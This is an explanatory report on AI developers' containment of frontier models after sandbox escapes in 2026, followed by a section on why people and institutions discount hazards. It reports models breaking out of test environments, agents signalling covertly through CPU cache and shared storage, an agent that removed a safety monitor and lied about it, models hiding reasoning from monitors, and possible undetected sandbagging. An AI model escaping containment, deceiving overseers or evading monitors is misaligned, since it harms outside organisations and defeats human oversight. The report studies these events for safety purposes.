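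OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, on-call staff had found an isolation failure and let the test continue.

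The escape on 20 September, which OpenAI traced to a mistake in its DNS settings, tested this rule. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that monitors detected the activity within 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not end the training run until about two and a half hours after the first connection. If staff received an alert at the 15-minute mark, the August rule would have required them to pause the run by about the 45th minute, but they took more than three times as long. Staff may have been alerted late or been slow to decide. The delay was still shorter than in July, when OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests.

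OpenAI paused frontier training again and restarted it on 1 October. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days. On 23 October the company publicly described the new arrangement. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) quotes its central requirement, that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". This promise covers breaches by the model itself, while OpenAI's earlier ones had dealt mainly with people who might steal a model.

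### A stored copy of the web

Agents in training still use browsers, but the pages they open are copies that OpenAI has saved. If the statistics agent from the first section searched for documentation, an index would list the matching copies and the agent would open one. If it filled in a form or tried to log in, nothing would change on the real site. According to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*, OpenAI also uses simulated internet environments. These presumably let agents practise tasks that a saved page cannot support, such as making a booking.

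OpenAI had built this offline environment before the September escape. The company's statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, describes the model as finding a way outside it. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* therefore seems to have the order wrong when it gives the later tests of the barriers as the reason for going offline. This order means the stored web had already failed once as a barrier, through a service that had little to do with web pages.

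Offline training protects outsiders at the stage when OpenAI can rely least on a model's alignment, but it has drawbacks for both usefulness and safety. OpenAI acknowledges that live access helps teach models to browse. An agent trained only on copies of the web first uses the real web when employees or customers run it, so some of the evidence about how it behaves online comes later.

The training environment also kept some outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* lists metrics, logging and authentication as their purposes. Metrics show engineers whether the machines and the training run are working properly, logging records what happened, and authentication checks that a person or program has permission to use a system. Closing these connections could make the environment harder to supervise. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI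 disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

In November, OpenAI described network perimeters that cut the entire cluster off from the internet. That sounds stricter than what it described in October, but it is unclear whether the company had removed the remaining services or only placed them behind tighter controls.

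OpenAI intends to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those improvements would be. Outsiders therefore have no published standard for judging a future decision to reconnect the models.

### Attacking the barriers with OpenAI's own models

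After the September escape, OpenAI assembled teams of agents to red-team its research environment, which means attacking it to find weaknesses. The agents ran on some of the company's most capable models, including the forthcoming GPT‑6 Astra Cyber, and used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

OpenAI built isolated copies of its research infrastructure for the tests, so that a successful attack would not allow access to the real one. It gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing possible flaws. The agents' objectives were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes.

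In some tests, OpenAI assumed that an agent had already left its sandbox, got past the monitors and taken full control of the underlying machine, then checked whether it could still reach the internet. This is a sensible way to test defence in depth, because testers who start inside a strong sandbox may not discover that the network filter behind it is weak.

The agents found weaknesses of three main kinds.

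| Weak point | What the agents managed to do | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual machines | Combined several flaws to run code on the machine underneath | Software patches, including fixes for the open-source projects it relies on |
| Services with outside connections | Found flaws in almost every one | Patches, tighter network limits and reports to the suppliers |
| Hardware and services that agents share | Passed test secrets between isolated virtual machines | New monitoring checks for this kind of communication |

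The flaws in connected services most resemble what went wrong in July. In one test, an agent used an approved connection to make an authentication service fetch an outside web address, much as agents had done with the package store in July. OpenAI had reduced the number of such services by the time of the test, but the few that remained had the same basic weakness, because each could reach both sides of the barrier.

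The hidden communication is harder to prevent. Besides the processor's cache, agents used shared storage, competition for processor time and a store of security certificates in the offline web system. The storage method closely resembles the disk-timing leak that Lampson described in 1973. Tom's Hardware reports that most of these channels were slow and hard for models to exploit, but it also cites a 2017 demonstration in which researchers sent data through the cache between two virtual machines at Amazon, fast enough to control a computer remotely.

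OpenAI's new checks aim to detect such messages. Giving every agent its own physical machine would close the cache channel but leave a lot of expensive hardware partly idle. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* concludes that monitoring is now the defence against side channels that offline training leaves open.

### How much the tests prove

The attackers' advantages make their failures more informative, since an agent in an ordinary training run would not normally have the source code. Their successes are weaker evidence about what a model would do by itself, because OpenAI told the agents to break out and, in most of the hidden-communication tests, pointed them to the channel or gave them a method for using it.

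In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI claims only that the agents found no easy way to get online that its monitors would have missed. That doesn't rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The monitors also noticed the September escape, but the training run continued for more than two hours. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI's monitors currently catch all attempts, which is a stronger claim than the one in OpenAI's statement.

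A more basic limit is that today's models can find only the flaws within their ability, and OpenAI expects future models to discover others. The attackers might also hold back without being detected, which OpenAI acknowledges GPT‑6 Astra can do. Nothing in the published results suggests that this happened, but a list of the flaws that agents reported would not include any they withheld.

OpenAI designed, ran and reported the tests itself, and both DIGIT and Tom's Hardware rely on its account. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor and two other projects that companies use to isolate programs. The maintainers of this open-source software can confirm individual flaws. The fixes benefit everyone who uses the software, but they do not show whether OpenAI's barriers work as a whole.

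One partial check does not require OpenAI's cooperation. Green notes that outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. If traces of unreleased OpenAI models kept appearing with dates after 1 October, that would be evidence of another leak. Finding none would be less informative, because an agent might leave no trace or nobody might look in the right place.

### Deciding whether a training run may start

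OpenAI has made this kind of red-teaming part of its safety cases and has reserved computing power to continue it. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. For a training run, the central claim might be that an agent cannot reach the internet without setting off an alarm in time for staff to stop it. Failed attacks by the red team would support part of this claim. Records of how quickly staff stopped earlier runs would also matter, but the September record would be poor evidence that staff can act in time.

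A safety case can go out of date quickly. OpenAI's researchers constantly change their environments, and a single new exception in the network filter could invalidate the previous week's tests. Continuous red-teaming is therefore more useful than an annual inspection, provided someone has the authority to stop a run when the agents find something serious.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is stricter than the 2025 rulebook, which tied most safeguards to release. But OpenAI still writes the argument, gathers the evidence and judges the result. Biological laboratories have a similar arrangement when a committee from their own institution reviews their experiments.

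The November post also draws a broader lesson from July, that OpenAI "should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". The company now monitors models in most internal and external uses, including all internal use with tools. OpenAI's technical report on the break-in had already added incident response to the usual list of containment, monitoring and alignment. This was useful because in both July and September the company had warnings before it managed to stop its agents.

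Monitoring also has weaknesses. OpenAI found in 2025 that a model that knows about monitoring can learn to write reasoning that hides its intentions, as The Straits Times notes in *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an Astra agent doing internal coding work had removed a safety monitor and then lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. A sandbox that keeps the monitor out of an agent's reach would make removing it harder. Even if sandboxing is insufficient, as OpenAI believes, that is no reason to spend less on it, because the monitoring meant to compensate for its failures also depends on it.

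### What the safeguards cost

Monitoring is the only change for which OpenAI has given a percentage overhead. In August, it estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than adjusting its weights. If agents use 100 hours of processor time to generate their actions, the monitors use about 20 more.

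Monitoring increases a company's total computing by a smaller percentage, because developers also use computing power for things other than monitored inference. If monitored inference made up a quarter of OpenAI's total (a hypothetical share), monitoring would add 5% to that total. The Straits Times reports that monitoring needs 20% more computing power, which would be right for the whole company only if all its computing were monitored inference. OpenAI also warns that the increase varies substantially between kinds of work.

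Delays are harder to measure. The two-week pause and the 11-day pause add up to 25 days, or about a third of the time between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and the restart on 1 October. This total overstates the interruption because the earlier pause covered only reinforcement learning on models intended for release, but it also leaves out delays to many Astra jobs, which were still waiting in August for environments that met the new standards. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to those environments first, so other research probably waited longest.

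OpenAI wrote of "substantial engineering work" and great cost, but its August post doesn't state how much it spent or how many engineers were involved. As a very rough estimate, the 300 billion tokens used in the red-team tests would cost $3 million at an assumed price of $10 per million. OpenAI's own cost per token is probably lower, and the estimate excludes the engineers who built the copies and repaired the flaws. Even so, finding the weaknesses appears to cost far less than training a frontier model, which had already passed $100 million with GPT‑4.

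False alarms also take up staff time. Before the break-in became public, OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model repeatedly tried to get around restrictions. The company restored limited access with a monitor that could pause a session and ask the user to review it. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI later adjusted it to interrupt people less often. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be minor. Reducing interruptions risks making the monitor miss more, so good monitoring requires tolerating some needless stops.

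OpenAI has also accepted slower releases. It wrote in November that the new requirements slow its model releases, and named GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model it had held back. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, whom it describes as OpenAI's head of research, on the company's commitment to higher safety standards even when they affect the pace of internal development. OpenAI has an obvious reason to say this after an embarrassing accident, but the pauses make it more credible than a promise of future spending would, because OpenAI gave up time it could have spent ahead of its competitors.

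### Should developers simply disconnect their models?

The OpenAI security engineer who objected to calls for a simple sandbox wrote that almost every one of his posts on X drew five to ten comments about sandboxing, some asking why the company couldn't just disconnect its models. He thought the comments showed how little outsiders understood about training and testing at a frontier lab. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he considered sandboxing tractable, though harder than it sounds.

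Both sides were partly right. OpenAI was able to train its best models without the live web, which is much of what the commenters wanted. But this did not disconnect the models completely, and the agents found flaws in nearly every service that still had a connection. TechRadar's contributor, whose company sells development environments, had argued that the July incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. That is probably true, but the October results suggest that good configuration is difficult even for a company that has just had a serious accident and is looking hard for mistakes.

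A full air gap would remove those remaining services. Steven Adler objects that research teams would then have to work inside the data centres, because any remote access is a connection. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, he co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit that develops standards for controlling AI. He therefore has no obvious motive to play down the need for control.

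His doubt was about one company accepting this overhead alone. If every developer had to do the same, none would lose ground to the others, and the case for an air gap would be stronger. He also compared the July break-in to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people on the ground. This suggests a problem with leaving the decision to the company, which would bear the overhead of an air gap while much of the benefit went to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

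Even with an air gap, agents on the same physical machine could exchange messages through its cache, and staff would still carry software in and results out. Some industrial plants use an intermediate option, a one-way link whose hardware lets data out but not in. An AI developer could export its logs over such a link, and an agent that sent a message through it would never receive a reply. The agent could still leak a password, but it could not carry out a break-in step by step as OpenAI's agents did in July. A one-way link would not work for authentication, which requires a reply.

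An air gap seems easier to justify for short tests of a model's hacking skill than for all research. These tests need fewer staff and tools, and they deliberately encourage the behaviour that makes an escape dangerous. Adler's objection is strongest for everyday research, where many people need frequent access.

### Anthropic, other developers and governments

Anthropic began to limit internet access in October, after halting its hacking tests and searching its old transcripts. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, places this step two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI had already built its offline world by 20 September.

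Reports disagree about what Anthropic restricted. The New Indian Express reports that it limited internet access for its newest models, while TechCentral.ie reports that it ended live web access in its internal evaluations. If TechCentral.ie is right, the measure is narrower than OpenAI's, but it covers the kind of work during which Anthropic's models carried out their known break-ins. The models had used connections that people wrongly believed were closed, so the change will help only if somebody checks each environment, including those built by outside testing firms.

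TechCentral.ie and The Vanguard USA compare OpenAI only with Anthropic, so it is unclear whether Google, Meta and xAI have made similar changes.

The government response is also hard to establish. IANS reports that the White House issued a directive for AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside organisations, including some US government websites. IANS gives no date, title or wording for the directive. The article also dates OpenAI's September escape to 2 September instead of 20 September, so it is not reliable enough by itself to establish that the directive exists or that companies must obey it.

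Political pressure is better documented. The Straits Times reports that the incidents prompted more than 1,000 technology workers to sign a petition asking the US government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development. According to UNN, US Democrats were calling for stricter regulation in October, and the heads of AI companies had discussed what to do after a large-scale incident that could cause public outcry. A binding rule on isolation would affect Adler's objection, because competitors would face the same overhead.

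## Why do amateurs and institutions discount hazards?

OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models' internet access only after the break-ins of 2026, although both companies' records already contained signs of trouble. Psychologists and sociologists have several explanations for delays like this. People who judge a rare hazard by their own experience usually have no accident to learn from, and organisations can get used to warning signs. Even a developer that judges the risk correctly may skip a precaution because other people would suffer most of the harm. But people exaggerate some hazards, so a tendency to discount them can't be taken for granted.

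### Learning about rare accidents from experience

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein published a study in which 258 college students compared their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates'. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to their classmates, and bad events less likely. Some must have been too optimistic, because the students' chances couldn't on average be better than the class average. Weinstein then asked students to list what affected their chances of eight events, and showed the lists to another group. Students who read the lists were less optimistic about those events than students usually were, but still somewhat optimistic. People seem to remember the precautions they take and forget that others take them too.

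Some of this optimism may come from the method. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011) shows that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern. Suppose that five students in a class of 100 will catch a disease and everyone knows which five. The other 95 correctly rate their risk as slightly below average, say −1 on a scale from −3 to +3. The five are far above average but can't answer higher than +3. The mean answer is (95 × −1 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −0.8, which looks like optimism although nobody has made a mistake. Defenders of Weinstein's finding reply that this problem mainly affects comparisons between a group and its own average, and that other research compares a person's forecast with an objective standard.

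People may also think only about themselves when asked to compare their chances with other people's. Someone who considers an event unlikely for themselves may rate their chances as below average, forgetting that it is unlikely for everyone else too. This would make people look optimistic about rare harms and pessimistic about rare good luck, and later experiments found this pattern. Both explanations predict that most people will expect rare accidents to happen to somebody else.

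Direct experience can mislead people even when they make no comparison with others. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half learned by pressing two buttons, each of which produced a random result from one of the gambles. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for money. In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble attracted 36% of the students who had read the odds and 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

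The students who pressed buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 presses per problem, or about seven per button. If each press has a 10% chance of a large loss, seven presses will produce no such loss 48% of the time. On average across the problems, 78% of these students saw the rare result less often than expected from its true odds.

Critics argued that this shortage of examples explained most of the gap, and that the students weren't underweighting anything they knew about. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, maintain that people underweight rare events beyond what unlucky sampling can explain. Publishing other people's accidents should correct much of the problem if the critics are right, but will help less if Barron and Ursino are. In other experiments, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of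 losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first but switched to the gamble within five rounds of feedback, even though they had been told the odds at the start.

The same arithmetic applies to people who run AI agents. Suppose one run in 1,000 causes an accident, and 10,000 people each do 100 runs. Each person has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of seeing no accident, so about 9,000 people will have a perfect record, and many of them will conclude that their precautions are good enough. Yet all 10,000 people together will cause about 1,000 accidents in a million runs. A company that did all million runs could see every accident, provided it searched its records. So this explanation fits hobbyists better than large developers, although each employee of a large developer may also see only a small part of its records.

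### How carefully do people supervise their agents?

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

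Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a special environment with none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automated check that replaces most requests and that caught 89% of the same commands. But the drop in blocking over long sessions is harder to explain by the environment, because all the testers worked in the same kind.

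Many users remove permission requests altogether. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. Most of these rules were extremely broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program to run allows nearly anything, because the program can delete files or start other commands.

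Surveys suggest that knowing about the danger doesn't make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 36% for internet access and connected tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. The sample was not representative, and the survey can't establish whether knowledge affects behaviour.

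Developers often have a practical reason for approving permission requests quickly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes one who said that checking defeats the purpose "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 20.6% approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. However, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. Approving requests without reading them in a good sandbox may be safer than reading them all on an unprotected computer.

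Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a summary of Anthropic's research, reports that new users let Claude Code act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may sensibly have shifted their attention from routine requests to moments when something looked wrong. But interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, and a deleted database may be impossible to recover.

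A sandbox reduces the need for constant attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. Yet Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers said they restricted what their agents could access. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and found automatic approval in 80 of them. People rarely report sessions that went well, so this proportion is not an accident rate.

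Hobbyists have no security department to correct a bad configuration. Many use OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on their own device and takes instructions through messaging apps. *ASTELD* (2026) cites counts from late March 2026 of more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet, at least 15,000 of which attackers could take over through known flaws. These counts are second-hand and don't show what each owner had connected to the agent. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to mistakes in configuration, cloud hosting and users' own choices, but a user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) blames a default setting that let in anyone who found the computer's address. If that user is right, some people were not discounting the hazard, because they never knew they had a decision to make.

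Amateur biology raises similar problems. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may bring more hobbyists and poorly resourced laboratories into work with dangerous organisms, outside normal safety procedures. It gives no accident figures for amateurs, so it can't show how their safety record compares with that of professionals. Amateur biologists have to obtain organisms and equipment, which gives suppliers and community laboratories a chance to intervene. By contrast, someone installing an AI agent needs only a computer, and can give the agent access to their email, passwords and bank account in an afternoon.

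### The Challenger disaster

An organisation with thousands of engineers can also misjudge a hazard that it has studied for years. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen that hot gas damaged these rings on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they worked out what had gone wrong and applied fixes such as heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned about the cold weather but lacked the data to persuade the managers.

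The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because no disaster has followed yet. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the shuttle launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She told Times Higher Education that the actions she had first taken for rule violations fully complied with NASA's rules. This makes the problem harder to prevent, because stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have stopped the launch.

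Vaughan's account replaced an earlier one based on groupthink, in which a close-knit group suppresses doubts and dismisses outsiders. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* notes that the engineers who gave the warning worked for an outside company, which fits that theory. But groupthink mainly explains what went wrong in the meeting, while normalisation explains why people were already used to damaged O-rings when they arrived. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary from a US health agency, adds that parts of NASA didn't share what they knew with each other.

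The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ran from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Earlier rockets had failed far more often, on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, and Feynman thought that even careful selection and inspection of parts might only bring the risk slightly below 1 in 100.

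Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. If the risk of a loss was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without one was still 79%. Those successes were therefore almost no evidence for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 over the engineers'. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% at a risk of 1 in 100, and about one in a million at a risk of 1 in 100,000.

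Feynman also described how officials misused the term "safety factor". On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Engineers normally use that term for a bridge that could carry three times its expected load without damage. If one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has already failed. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights.

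NASA still discounted hazards despite its experience. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance issue.

### Complicated systems and neglected repairs

The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful that better judgement could prevent such disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators can't foresee, and where one failure leads to another too quickly for anybody to intervene. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, so the operators misread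 what was happening. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make a system more complicated and create new ways for it to fail.

Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complicated and dangerous but have had few disasters. They credited constant training, backup systems and the authority of junior staff to stop an operation. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because a long period without an accident can always mean that the accident is still to come. The theory is most useful as a warning that another barrier may not help if it needs its own connections, passwords and exceptions.

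In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins use the title phrase for events that catch an organisation unprepared even though its leaders had all the information they needed. One of their examples is that government auditors had reported weaknesses in US airport security for years before the attacks of September 2001. Prevention costs money immediately, and if it works, nobody sees the disaster it prevented. Leaders may also fail to bring together what different departments know, while groups that benefit from delay resist change.

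The leaking drains at Pirbright fit this description closely. After the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2007, investigators found that people had been worried about the old pipes for several years. The research institute, the vaccine manufacturer and the agriculture department had discussed replacing them, but nobody had provided the money. The department also licensed work with the virus, so it was regulating a site whose repairs it might have to help pay for. Everyone involved could know the pipes were bad and still have a reason to wait for somebody else to pay.

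### When skipping a precaution pays

Suppose that a barrier would cost an AI developer $10 million in delays and prevent an accident that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening. The accident would cost the developer $50 million and outsiders $200 million. (These figures are invented.) The barrier saves the developer an expected $5 million, so a developer that estimates the risk accurately but considers only its own losses won't build it. The expected saving rises to $25 million when outsiders' losses are included, so society would be better off with the barrier.

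Making the developer pay for outsiders' losses would change this decision, but better information would not. If the developer instead honestly underestimated the chance of an accident as 0.1%, it would reject the barrier even if it had to pay for all the damage. In that case, better information would change its decision.

The two causes are hard to separate because people who benefit from a low estimate find it easier to believe. Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to outsiders or believed their own figures. He suggested that they may have wanted to reassure the government to protect their funding. Vaughan puts more weight on sincere belief. Both can be right about the same organisation, since managers may later come to use a figure themselves that was first used to reassure the government.

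Individual users face a smaller version of the problem. An agent that works without interruption saves its user time every day. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automated approval completed about 25% more code changes, although the most active teams may have been the first to adopt it. But if the agent damages a shared database or leaks a customer's records, colleagues and customers suffer much of the harm.

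### Testing the explanations on AI developers

The decisions described in earlier sections fit these explanations to different degrees.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little experience of accidents | Anthropic's first review found break-ins in only about one test run in 23,500 | The company had records of all the runs and could have searched them earlier |
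| Normalisation of deviance | OpenAI's staff found an isolation failure in June and let the test continue | The known warnings cover a few months at one company, whereas NASA's problem lasted for years |
| Normal accident | One package store connected many agents, and repairing it left other flaws | Staff had days or weeks in which to intervene |
| Predictable surprise | Researchers had warned since at least 2016 that an AI system might hack its way out of a test | They could not say when models would become capable of it |
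| Incentives | Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause | OpenAI later accepted pauses and delayed releases, though only after public embarrassment |

Normalisation fits OpenAI's response in June better than Perrow's theory does, because the staff had evidence of a problem and time to act. But one decision by on-call staff is little evidence for a claim about a company's culture. Vaughan had years of documents showing how NASA redefined acceptable damage after successive flights.

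Anthropic seems to have discovered the incidents late because it didn't think to check, rather than because it refused to spend the money. Its July review found the first three within about a day, so the check could hardly have been too expensive to do in the spring. Anthropic could still have had an incentive not to check, since companies may avoid looking for bad news about their own products. Offline training, by contrast, required months of engineering, and the cost and delay alone could explain why OpenAI waited.

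Staff testimony gives more support to incentives as an explanation. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and asked for protection for employees who raise concerns. These statements were about safety more broadly, not sandboxes, and people who resign or sign such letters are not typical employees. Still, some insiders blamed commercial pressure before any of the 2026 escapes, so hindsight can't explain their view.

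### Other explanations, and the danger of hindsight

Developers may not have known how capable their models were. OpenAI ran the July tests to find out, and a company can't discount a danger it hasn't yet measured. Developers may also have disagreed in good faith about the value of containment. Some researchers thought containment would fail against a superintelligent system and that weaker systems didn't need it, and a manager who accepted both views would have spent little on sandboxes even without bias. Or developers may have judged theft of the model more urgent and put their limited staff and money into preventing it.

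Evidence from before the accident could help decide between these explanations. Feynman could show that NASA's engineers and managers disagreed because he had separate estimates from each. For the shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer estimated a risk of 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, and its managers 1 in 100,000. Outsiders don't know how likely OpenAI's engineers and managers thought an escape was before July. Ignorance would be a poor explanation if the engineers had given a high figure and managers had rejected it, while incentives would matter less if everyone had given a low one.

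Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge earlier decisions. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical conflicts and told some of them how each one ended. Those who knew an outcome rated it more likely than other readers did, and tended to believe they would have seen it coming. Anyone who reads about the agents' message boards today knows that they led to a break-in. The on-call staff saw them alongside other alerts, and it is unknown how many of those were harmless.

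Feynman found that before the Challenger disaster, NASA had relaxed its standards for the shuttle's main engines in much the same way as for the O-rings. Inspectors had found cracks in turbine blades, which US aviation rules counted as failures. NASA began to count only a completely broken blade as a failure, and so treated cracks as a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem. All three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The same kind of reasoning therefore preceded both a disaster and a success, and an investigator who looked only at the O-rings would have overestimated how well the warning signs predicted failure. This doesn't excuse the reasoning, because a dangerous practice can still succeed most of the time.

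### Hazards that people overestimated

People who read about a rare danger often give it too much weight, while people who rely on experience often give it too little. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the students who read the odds chose as if rare events were more likely than they were. The researchers suggest that this difference may help explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccination. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor has given that vaccine for years and probably never seen a seizure. Similarly, someone who reads a detailed account of the July break-in may overestimate the danger of an ordinary agent, while an engineer who has watched thousands of uneventful runs may underestimate it.

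Institutions also overreact to hazards. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at a US Army base and killed one of them, the government launched a programme to vaccinate the whole population. About 45 million people were vaccinated, but the expected epidemic never came. The programme ended after officials noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. There was roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in total. The officials had faced uncertainty and a deadline, and they would have received much more criticism if they had done nothing and an epidemic had followed.

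Early fears about recombinant DNA and microbes on the Moon also turned out to be exaggerated, and OpenAI made a similar mistake with its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 it withheld the full version because it feared people might use it to produce misleading news and spam on a large scale. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was far weaker than the models that escaped in 2026 and did little harm, yet OpenAI was more cautious about it than about some models that broke into other organisations' systems. A constant tendency to discount hazards can't easily explain this. One difference is that in 2019 OpenAI was worried about what strangers would do with its model, while in 2026 it had to worry about its own tests.

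Overestimated hazards are often impossible to count, because a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. Before 2000, companies and governments spent, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might misread the new year's date. Little went wrong on 1 January. Some of the repairs prevented failures, but countries that had prepared much less also had few serious problems, and people still disagree about how much of the money was wasted.

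## Is the low priority given to containment a mistake?

People can neglect a hazard for bad reasons and still be right to give it low priority. Containment deserves a higher priority if developers would prevent more harm by building better barriers than by putting the same effort into alignment, monitoring or faster repairs.

### The case for a higher priority

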